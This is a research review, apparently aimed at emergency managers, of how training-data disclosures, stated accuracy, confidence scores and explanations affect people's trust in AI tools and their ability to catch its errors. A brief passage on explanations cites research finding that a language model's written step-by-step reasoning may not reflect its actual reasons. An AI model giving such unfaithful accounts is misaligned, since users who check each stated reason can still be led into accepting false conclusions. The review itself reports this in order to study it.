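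Chen and Sundar proposed a path with two steps. Better labelling makes the data seem more credible, and more credible data make people trust the system. Good labels raised perceived credibility by 3.15 points on a seven-point scale, which is unsurprising when the alternative was smiling faces labelled as sad. Each further point of credibility went with 0.21 points more "cognitive trust", the belief that the system is competent and reliable. Multiplying the two gives the effect along the whole path:

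3.15 × 0.21 ≈ 0.66 points

That is an average over all participants, and the effect differed greatly between those who saw the system fail and those who did not. The next table gives the effect of good labelling along the same path for people who had watched a crowd worker do the labelling. Affective trust is an emotional bond with the system. Behavioural trust, despite its name, is a stated willingness to act on the system's advice rather than a measure of behaviour.

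| What people saw the system do | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Behavioural trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.35 | +1.60 | +2.32 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | +0.66 | +1.29 | +1.78 |
| Get both Black faces wrong | +0.04 | +1.08 | +1.39 |

When the system showed bias, people who found the training data credible had hardly more cognitive trust in the system (belief in its competence) than people who did not. This looks like good judgement, since correct labels are a poor reason to trust a system that has just misread every Black face it was shown. The source of the labels made no significant difference, but the comparison was weaker than planned because everyone who could skip the labelling task chose to do it.

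The other two columns are more worrying because they show that, even after the biased results, people who had seen good labels felt warmer towards the system and were more willing to take its advice. Chen and Sundar call this overtrust, which may be a little strong, because average willingness across the experiment was only 3.06 out of 7, below the midpoint. Participants also saw just four results and may have put the two errors down to bad luck. In addition, the second step of the path is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not how credible each person found them. Still, if responders react in the same way, a vendor's display of neatly labelled damage photographs could make them more willing to follow a map that they have already seen miss a whole neighbourhood.

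### Gaps that people do not notice

People can easily spot a mislabelled face, but they can't tell from a sample of correct labels what is missing from the data. Chen and Sundar studied this problem with Eunchae Jang in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 769 people. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the happy faces in one experiment were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In another, some participants saw only white faces.

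Most participants did not notice any bias. Black participants were more likely to notice it, especially when the unhappy faces were all Black. People generally judged the system's fairness by its results, and they paid little attention to the data once they had seen biased results.

This makes it less likely that responders will infer a tool's weak points by looking at its training images. The hurricane model's training set could contain thousands of correctly labelled houses, and an emergency manager looking through them would have to notice that there were no apartment blocks. The Black participants' answers suggest that people are more likely to notice a gap that concerns them. A local building inspector might therefore spot the missing apartment blocks sooner than an official at state headquarters, though none of these experiments involved images of buildings.

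### Describing the data in words and charts

People may do better if someone describes the data for them. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed short question-and-answer descriptions of training data for ordinary users. The descriptions covered how the developers had collected the data, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, known problems and general facts. The researchers showed 27 people, nine of whom had experience of machine learning, four imaginary systems with these descriptions. The data for the bail decision and facial expression recognition systems had obvious warning signs, such as small samples and uneven demographics, while the data for the university admissions and speaker recognition systems was fairly balanced.

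Median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with warning signs, on a scale from 6 to 42. Participants appropriately trusted the systems with warning signs less, a response the forecasters' study could not test because it had no badly trained product. But 26.5 is above the scale's midpoint of 24, so the typical participant still slightly trusted systems with evident flaws. The comparison is also weak because the warning signs always came with the same two systems, and people may distrust a computer that recommends bail whatever its training data.

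In interviews, 22 of the 27 participants said that the content of the descriptions affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided a description, which they took as a sign of honesty. For those five, an honest description of bad data might have raised their trust as much as a description of good data. Eighteen participants named the demographics as the most influential part, and 12 said that the charts helped them see possible bias. One participant with machine-learning experience reasoned that an admissions model with only 1% Indian students in its data might not work for an Indian applicant. An emergency manager who had a chart of building types could reason the same way about local buildings.

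The results may differ from those of the 2025 experiments because of how the information was presented. A chart shows that a group makes up 1% of the data, while someone looking at a set of images has to count. But the participants also differed, and researchers asked those in the 2021 study to go through the descriptions, a prompt that a busy official would not have.

*Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024) compared two ways of presenting such descriptions. Its 39 participants criticised an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a continuous story or through questions they could select. The format affected what they criticised and how accurately. According to a project summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people who chose questions felt more in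 control and made more precise points, but they investigated what they already suspected and missed problems they had not thought to ask about. People who read the story connected more of the problems with one another. The story would suit the earthquake city better, because an official who has never considered how apartment blocks collapse won't select a question about them.

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, a study of 32 people, Anik and Bunt (2026) found that detailed descriptions raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding compared with summaries, but took more mental effort. Revealing the detail in stages did not effectively reduce that effort. Participants still preferred the detailed versions. They were not in the middle of an emergency, though, so their preference is more relevant to learning about training data beforehand, as the forecasters wanted,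 than to working in a control room at night.

### Trust ratings and caught errors

None of these studies measured whether people who knew about the training data then caught more of a tool's errors. The forecasters rated prototypes and sorted notes, but they did not use the prototypes to issue forecasts. Chen and Sundar asked people how willing they would be to follow the system. In 2021 Anik and Bunt named the lack of behavioural data as a main limitation of their work. Their later studies of written critiques come closer, because naming a gap in the data is a first step towards finding the errors it causes. A person still has to recognise a case that falls into the gap and overrule the tool on it, while accepting the tool's output elsewhere.

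Trust ratings could even be misleading about who benefits from the disclosure. Suppose two analysts in the earthquake city both rate the damage model's trustworthiness at 7, then learn that its training data included no apartment blocks. One keeps the rating at 7, because the model is excellent on houses, and sends the inspectors to the apartment blocks. The other lowers the rating to 4 and starts doubting all the labels, including the 65 correct ones on houses. In a study of trust ratings, the disclosure would appear to have affected only the second analyst, although the first used it to find the errors.

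## Does knowing what a tool can do lead people to trust it the right amount?

Responders have to guess less when they know how a tool has performed than when they know only what data it was trained on. If someone has tested the damage model on apartment blocks after an earthquake, responders don't have to infer from its training images how well it will work there. They can learn about performance from a stated accuracy figure, such as "90% accurate", from a list of known failures, such as collapsed ground floors, or by using the tool and seeing how often it is right.

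A list of the kinds of cases a tool gets wrong can help users identify particular outputs that are likely to be wrong, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do. However, users have to recognise when a case is of a kind on the list. They can also learn to identify likely errors from experience, but this takes many cases, and someone has to find out the right answers.

### How accurate do responders want a tool to be?

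Some first responders would accept a fairly inaccurate tool. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about robots that report which people and objects are in a scene, where they are and what dangers they pose. On average, the responders wanted this information to be 74.6% accurate before they would trust it and 67.8% accurate before they would find it useful. It makes sense that the second figure is lower, since a doubtful report of a gas tank in the next room may still be worth checking.

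Twenty of the 22 respondents gave figures. Of the other two, one would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was. The other said the requirement depended on the occasion, but expected such sensors to do better than human perception. The researchers recruited through their own professional contacts, and most respondents liked robots, so responders in general might set higher thresholds.

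The two who gave no figure arguably had the better answer, because "75% accurate" could describe a robot that misses a quarter of the victims or one that reports victims who are not there. A rescue crew would treat those robots very differently.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose software divides drone photographs of a disaster area into 1,000 tiles and flags those that seem to show a survivor. It flags 75% of the tiles that hold a survivor (its sensitivity) and leaves 75% of the other tiles unflagged (its specificity). The software is therefore 75% accurate however many survivors there are, which is about the level of accuracy at which the average respondent would trust it.

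Suppose 20 of 1,000 tiles hold a survivor. The software flags 15 of them, along with a quarter of the other 980, which adds 245 false alarms. Only 15 of its 260 alarms, or 6%, are real. Suppose an equally accurate detector looks for damaged buildings, and 300 tiles show damage. It flags 225 of these and 175 of the 700 undamaged tiles, so 225 of its 400 alarms, or 56%, are real.

| | Survivors (20 tiles) | Damage (300 tiles) |
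|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 15 | 225 |
| False alarms | 245 | 175 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 6% | 56% |
| Targets missed | 5 | 75 |
| Share of unflagged tiles that hide a target | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* is the specificity and *b* is the base rate, the share of tiles that hold what the detector is looking for. A vendor can measure *s* and *c* before a sale, but *b* depends on the disaster.

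A crew that expected three in four alarms to be real would trust them too much in both searches, and far too much in the search for survivors. The alarms are still useful in that search, because the 260 flagged tiles contain 15 of the 20 survivors, while 260 tiles picked at random would contain about five. The crew should search the flagged tiles first and expect most of them to be empty.

A useless tool can even have higher overall accuracy than a useful one. Software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate in the search for survivors. People seem to care which errors a tool makes. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes a survey by Kay and colleagues in which users judged whether tools for four imaginary applications were good enough. Users tended to give more weight to sensitivity than to the share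 of alarms that were real, though how much more varied with the application.

A chatbot's accuracy score shows how many questions it answers correctly, but not whether it guesses on the rest or responds "I don't know." Suppose an emergency manager puts 100 factual questions to each of two chatbots. The first answers 70 correctly, guesses wrongly on 18 and responds "I don't know" to the other 12. The second answers 60 correctly, guesses wrongly on 2 and responds "I don't know" to the other 38.

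The first chatbot has more knowledge, but only about 80% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 97% for the second. A manager with no time to check answers would be safer with the second. The manager could tell which is which by testing both on questions with known answers about local shelters and evacuation routes.

### When the stated figure and experience disagree

Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Participants paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the model and its stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. If responders choose in the same way, they could focus on a high accuracy figure and fail to ask where the vendor measured it.

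In their experiments, Yin and colleagues asked people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. After 20 cases, they saw their own accuracy and the model's, and then did 20 more.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same predictions but were told that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or were given no figure. Halfway through, all of them learned that the model had got 80% of the first 20 cases right. Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had been told 90% or 95%, while those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer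 before the feedback. It still had an effect afterward but explained only 1.4%. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though a result with such small payments is weak evidence about decisions in which lives are at risk.

The second experiment, with 757 people, varied how many of the first 20 cases participants saw the model get right. When it got all 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60%. When it got only 55% right, the difference was no longer detectable.

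In the third experiment, each of 1,042 people saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct. People who had seen better results at the start followed these predictions more often. Since the advice was the same for everyone, at least one group must have followed it too often or too rarely.

Twenty cases are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time will get between 13 and 19 out of 20 right in about 96% of such samples, so its observed accuracy could easily be 65% or 95%. A few errors are therefore weak grounds for discarding the result of a large test. But if the vendor ran that test in a very different place, 20 local cases may be better evidence than thousands from the vendor's test.

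A later experiment largely confirmed these findings. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave the speed-dating task to 1,224 people, with stated accuracies of 60% or 90% and observed accuracies of 55% or 95%. After the feedback, observed accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's answer about four times as much as stated accuracy did. The confidence score attached to each prediction had no detectable effect on how often they switched. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too heavily on how the model performs in a small number of cases.

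Both papers measured how often people followed the model, without separating its correct predictions from its wrong ones. They show that telling people how well a model performs changes how much they rely on it, but not that it makes them better at spotting errors. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, by Schoeffer and others, points out that two changes to a tool can improve decisions equally, one by making people follow it more and the other by making them follow it less.

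An experiment on loan applications did measure appropriate reliance, and its results were less encouraging. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, noticed that speed-dating participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate still agreed with it only about 80% of the time, perhaps because they hadn't understood what the percentages meant. The researchers therefore used familiar analogies to explain the accuracy of a system that was right 75% of the time. They tested this on 281 people, then ran a second study in which each of 248 people saw analogies from several subject areas.

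The analogies did not help people, even those who were bad with numbers, follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Successful analogies made people report somewhat more trust but did not improve their reliance or performance. He and colleagues suspect that the participants overestimated their own skill at judging loans.

That explanation fits the speed-dating results, in which people seemed to compare the model's accuracy with their own. A paramedic who believes she is right 95% of the time has no reason to defer to a tool that is right 90% of the time, even if she is actually right only 80% of the time. To compare them properly, she needs to know her own accuracy as well as the tool's. Few responders know theirs, because they seldom learn the right answer in enough cases.

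Without feedback, people may judge a tool by whether it agrees with them. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports that Lu and Yin found in 2021 that when people had no information about a model's accuracy, their reliance depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. Agreement can badly mislead people when they and the tool make the same mistakes. An analyst who always overlooks collapsed ground floors would think well of a damage model that overlooks them too.

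### Explaining why a tool makes mistakes

A list of known failures shows people what kind of error to expect. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested something similar in an early set of experiments, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, by telling people why an automated aid might be wrong. Students at Cameron University looked at photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and used the aid to help decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased the students' trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this wasn't warranted.

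An explanation of a tool's error can make it seem excusable without helping anyone spot the next one. Suppose a vendor says that its survivor detector sometimes mistakes clothes on the ground for people. A drone operator could use this to check alarms more carefully when there are clothes in view. But the operator might only feel reassured that the false alarms have a cause, and still send crews to every alarm.

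Later work partly supports the finding that people turn against a tool once they see it fail. Yin and colleagues cite experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicted better than humans did. They also cite a contrary result from Yu and colleagues, who had people use an automated aid to look for faulty items on a simulated production line. Nobody told these users how accurate the aid was, but their trust settled at a level that matched its accuracy fairly well. Failures still affected their trust more than successes did.

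Many of the speed-dating participants trusted the model more after learning that it had got a fifth of the cases wrong, because they had done worse themselves. They saw only its overall score, though, not which predictions were wrong. Seeing a particular mistake may damage trust more, especially if the case looks easy. A detector that misses a man waving from a roof will seem useless, even if it finds people under rubble whom no human spotter would have noticed.

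The analogies used by He and colleagues also partly contrast with the soldier experiments, because they raised stated trust without changing reliance. The results may not conflict, since an analogy for "75%" explains how often a system is wrong, while Dzindolet and colleagues explained why it is wrong. Neither result showed that people would overrule the outputs that were wrong.

### What forecasters learn by using a tool

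*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined the 16 interviews about severe storms with 13 about coastal fog, which ran until July 2023. None of the 29 forecasters opposed using AI, though opponents may have declined to take part or not told the researchers their views.

Good experiences, their own or a colleague's, made forecasters more favourable towards machine-learning products. One had a good impression of a product after trying it in a testbed, where forecasters evaluate experimental tools, because it improved on the version already in use. Several others wanted to use the products themselves first, and one said forecasters needed "a peek under the hood" as well as verification statistics, to see what a product was responding to.

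In the later interviews, forecasters gave more accounts of using AI in real forecasting and expressed more reservations about it. This could be a sign of good calibration, because someone who has used a tool for a while should know more about its faults. But the later interviews also involved different forecasters, in different places, who were thinking about fog instead of storms, and those differences could explain the change too.

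Responders also have the least local experience with a tool in the conditions where they most need that experience. One forecaster feared that people would come to trust a machine-learning tool and then use it in conditions outside its training data. For extreme weather, this forecaster would choose a physics-based model over a machine-learning model whose training data included only one such event in the county. Even if a tool performs well throughout an ordinary year, its users may have little idea how it would handle a record flood.

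Even repeated success in real floods can be weak evidence that a flood model is dependable. A model that is right only 70% of the time may seem dependable to a county emergency manager who has used it five times and found it right each time. Such a model would be right five times in a row about one time in six, assuming the floods are independent.

First-hand judgements can also differ from measured performance. In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern reports on a 2024 testbed where forecasters and researchers compared three AI weather models with the GFS, a conventional American global model. They judged forecasts made seven days ahead and rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days. They preferred it more often than was justified by the objective scores, probably because its maps showed more realistic detail. The AI models in that test are now old, but people may still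 mistake realistic detail for accuracy. The finished look of the Isaias graphic could have misled readers in the same way.

McGovern describes forecasters as coming to trust AI guidance in three overlapping phases. They are first introduced to the tool, then explore it away from live forecasting, and finally watch it perform in real time. An emergency manager can go through the first two phases between disasters, but has to wait for a disaster to go through the third, unless the tool also has an everyday use in which the manager can check its results.

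### When the tool or the hazard changes

So far the tool's reliability has stayed the same while people learned about it. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, considers what happens when reliability changes. They identify three patterns in earlier experiments. A person's trust at one moment depends heavily on their trust the moment before. Failures change trust more than successes do. And when a tool's reliability is constant, people adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience with it.

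Those habits are sensible with a stable tool, but they make trust slow to adjust when reliability changes. A dispatcher who has used transcription software successfully for two years might see many errors before noticing that a new phone network has made it worse. Marusich and colleagues caution that most studies used systems with constant reliability, so researchers know much less about the rapid changes that emergencies bring.

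Trust can also stay low after a tool improves. In an experiment with 300 trials, one group's trust in its system fell even though the system went from 50% to 100% reliable. Trust did rise in a group whose system started at 70%. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that an AI system's confident wrong answers had lasting effects, as people staked less on its later answers and became worse at judging which of them were right. If an agency introduces a tool before it works properly, staff may therefore still ignore it after the vendor has fixed it.

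People may stop noticing an on-screen display of a system's current reliability, so the display may not correct how much they trust the system. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which participants kept relying too much on a system even though an indicator continuously displayed its reliability. Marusich and colleagues cite other work by the same pair in which prompts helped when they appeared just as someone was trusting the system too much or too little.

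A tool's record can go out of date even if the software stays the same. Suppose that four days into the search for survivors, only 4 of the 1,000 tiles still hold anyone alive. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the detector now flags 3 of these tiles and 249 with no survivors. About 1% of its alarms are real, down from 6%, so crews who had learned on the first day how often alarms were real would now trust them too much. A new kind of hazard is harder still, because a model that has predicted ten river floods well has no record for a dam failure, where the water arrives much faster.

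Some forecasters Wirz and colleagues interviewed believed that AI products learn continually from their mistakes. But developers usually train a model once and retrain it only occasionally. A user who believes otherwise might assume the software has learned from last week's error, when the same error will recur until someone retrains or corrects the software.

An update can make users' knowledge of a tool obsolete. Rechkemmer and Yin mention earlier research showing that people's trust depends partly on whether an updated model is compatible with their experience of the old one. Suppose a damage model labels 100 buildings, 30 of them with flat roofs. It gets 80 right, and 18 of its 20 errors are on flat roofs. A team that has learned this inspects all 30 flat-roofed buildings, corrects the 18 errors and ends with 98 correct labels.

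The vendor then releases a more accurate version that gets 88 right. Of its 12 errors, only 4 are on flat roofs and 8 are on pitched roofs. If the team keeps inspecting the same 30 buildings, it corrects 4 errors and ends with 92 correct labels, six fewer than before. If the vendor announced only that accuracy had risen from 80% to 88%, the team would have no reason to change which roofs it inspects.

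## Do confidence scores and explanations help people catch the AI's errors?

Confidence scores and explanations come with each output, so in principle users don't have to relearn a tool's weak points after every update. Accurate confidence scores sometimes help people catch errors. Explanations have a worse record, because in several experiments they made people more willing to accept the AI's output but no better at noticing when it was wrong.

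### What a confidence score is worth

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, if a calibrated tool gives each of a large number of roads a 90% chance of being passable, about 90% of them are passable. Trust calibration concerns the user's attitude rather than the tool's scores, and either kind of calibration can exist without the other.

Consider an AI tool that helps ambulance crews choose routes after a flood. It gives a score of 90% to each road it marks as passable, but only 70% of those roads really are. Checking a road by drone takes 10 minutes, while driving to a blocked road and turning back costs 60. If the check always gives the right answer and another route is open, it is worth making when

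(1 − *p*) × 60 > 10

where *p* is the probability that the road is passable. That holds whenever *p* is below about 83%. A crew that believes the score expects to lose 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes by driving straight on, so it skips the check. The true expected loss is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. The crew has reasoned correctly from a wrong number, and it loses 8 minutes more per road than it would have lost by checking.

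Scores that are too low also waste time. If the tool gave a score of 70% to roads that were passable 90% of the time, the crew would spend 10 minutes checking each road to avoid an expected loss of 6 minutes. But a wrong score does harm only if it changes what someone does. If the check took 30 minutes, it would be worth making only when *p* was below 50%, so the crew would be right to drive on whether the true figure was 90% or 70%.

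Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful, as the next table shows for 100 roads of which 70 are passable.

| Scores the tool gives | What the crew does | Expected time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every road (overconfident) | Checks none | 1,800 minutes |
| 70% for every road (calibrated) | Checks all 100 | 1,000 minutes |
| 90% for 50 roads and 50% for the other 50 (calibrated) | Checks the 50 doubtful roads | 800 minutes |

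A tool that gives every road a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the crew tell which roads are safer. The crew saves the last 200 minutes only because the scores separate safer roads from doubtful ones. When a vendor says its scores are "well calibrated", a buyer therefore still needs to know whether they make this distinction.

### When the scores are wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to inaccurate confidence scores. In each of two experiments, 126 online participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for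 another third and 80% for the rest. After ten practice photographs, everyone judged 30 more without being told which answers were right. People working alone got about 65% right.

In the first experiment, participants had no help in judging the scores, and most thought they were about right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

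In the second experiment, the researchers told participants before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also marked each practice answer and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the round. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
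|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning or feedback** | | | |
| Overreliance | 29.6% | 28.2% | 41.3% |
| Underreliance | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **Warning and feedback** | | | |
| Overreliance | 32.1% | 29.1% | 31.6% |
| Underreliance | 80.3% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without a warning, overconfident scores led people to accept more wrong advice than calibrated scores did, and underconfident scores led them to reject more correct advice. Both groups also gained much less from the AI than the calibrated group, although its answers were equally accurate.

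The warning and feedback reduced overreliance on the overconfident AI by about ten percentage points but raised underreliance by seven. The gain in accuracy rose only from 7.2 points to 8.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the underconfident AI, none of the changes in behaviour was significant.

People seem to have treated the warning as a reason to distrust the AI in general. Those with the overconfident AI trusted both its predictions and its scores less, though it was right as often as before. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions also fell, from an average rating of 5.0 to 4.4, even though a user who learns that a tool is better than its scores suggest should follow it more.

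The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reported 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so some people may have discounted the scores too heavily. This can't explain the results for the underconfident group, whose example was an AI that reported 70% confidence and was right 90% of the time. Since the warning and the feedback always came together, the experiments can't show which of them caused the effect.

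If users adjust poorly for a biased score, it is better to correct the score before they see it. Suppose an agency's records show that roads scored at 90% are passable 70% of the time. The software can then display 70%, and the crew needs no warning. Li and colleagues also regard better calibration as the real remedy. But a correction based on river floods may be wrong after an earthquake, when debris rather than water blocks the roads, and nobody will have the records to work out a new one. A warning may then be all the agency can offer.

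### Pilots in icy conditions

An older experiment with professionals gave a better result. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half saw a continually updated display of the network's confidence in its own performance.

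The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't have the desired effect, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. This is the relevant comparison for responders because it sets a figure for the current case against an overall figure.

These pilots had advantages over the people sorting city photographs. They knew how an iced aircraft behaves and could see within moments whether a response was working. Emergency managers rarely get such quick feedback. The study was also small, and its neural network is now outdated.

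Later evidence is less favourable. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, confidence scores had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the AI, so the scores probably didn't help them catch its errors.

### How an explanation could expose an error

According to Visser and colleagues, explanations can be used to show that an output is right or that it is wrong. Researchers who want explanations to increase trust tend to concentrate on the first use and neglect the second.

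Suppose the routing tool marks a bridge as passable and explains that a satellite image from 6:00 shows a dry road. The dispatcher remembers that a caller at 7:30 reported water over the bridge. The call is more recent than the image, so the dispatcher overrules the tool. The explanation helps here because the dispatcher read it, had independent evidence to compare it with, and noticed the conflict.

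Time pressure can interrupt this process at any point. A dispatcher with three calls waiting may be reassured by seeing an explanation without reading it. If nobody has called about the bridge yet, the dispatcher has nothing to compare with the image. Or the evidence may be in a colleague's notes and take too long to find. The dispatcher might also miss the time of the image if it is the ninth of twelve items on the screen.

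People who understand an explanation correctly can still be misled if it doesn't reflect how the tool reached its answer. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites research by Turpin on language models that write out their reasoning step by step. The written steps may not represent the actual reasons for the answer. A dispatcher could then check every stated reason, find nothing wrong and accept a false conclusion.

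### Seeing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it calculates its predictions. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some participants saw those amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Since everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, differences in behaviour came from the display.

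The model added $350,000 to its predicted price for every bathroom. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but the researchers included an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure had enough information to work out why.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's workings corrected the inflated price less than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict for ordinary apartments, so they had understood it but didn't use that understanding to find the mistake.

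People who could see how the model worked didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates were equally close to both models' predictions.

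Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In their final experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that an apartment had an unusual layout. Among people who saw the note, those who also saw the model's workings did about as well as those who didn't, so the workings were no longer a disadvantage but didn't help either. This suggests that flagging a building as unlike those in the training data might help users of a damage map more than showing how much weight the model gives to each feature of a roof.

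### Persuasion without better judgement

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. On three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

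The choice of an equally accurate AI was important because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the human and the best team. In those studies, even an explanation with no useful content could have raised accuracy by making people defer to the AI. So when a vendor reports that explanations improved its customers' decisions, the customers may only have deferred more often to an accurate AI.

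More recent explanations have the same weakness: in the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they didn't help people override wrong advice.

Explanations are only weakly associated even with trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring that correlation shows that differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Most of these studies involved older, non-generative AI.

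### What happens to performance across many experiments

Two meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, compare people working with AI to people alone or AI alone. They report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give less attention to these features and more to the task and to how well the human and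 the AI each perform alone.

In their second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI. As in the first analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Unlike in the first analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002).

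That is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random across the 420 papers, so experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. They also tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. And a gain over people alone could come from people accepting good advice more often, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

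When a chatbot explains why a chemical is dangerous in an enclosed space, a fire officer may learn something about the chemical. That could improve the officer's plan even if the officer gets no better at judging whether the chatbot is right. An analyst can hardly learn anything comparable from a highlighted patch on an aerial photograph.

### Displays for people supervising machines

Research on operators who supervise automated vehicles and other machines has produced more encouraging results. The displays in this research can show an automated agent's goal, the reason for its plan and the predicted outcome. For example, a drone planner might show that it is sending a drone along the northern route to search a school, that it selected this route because of the wind, and that the drone should arrive in 12 minutes.

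The goal, the reason and the expected outcome each give the operator something to check. If the crew has already searched the school, the goal is wrong. If the wind has changed, the reason no longer holds. If the drone hasn't arrived after 20 minutes, something has gone wrong that the operator may not have foreseen. The expected outcome is particularly useful because it lets the operator notice an error without understanding the software.

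*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues on transparent automation. It separates routine work from cases where the automation failed and people had to recover.

| Effect of greater transparency on | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
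| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency was associated with fewer errors both when the automation worked and when it failed, a much better result than laboratory studies of explanations would suggest. But the reduction was less than half as large when the automation failed, and operators' dependence on the automation rose much more in those cases.

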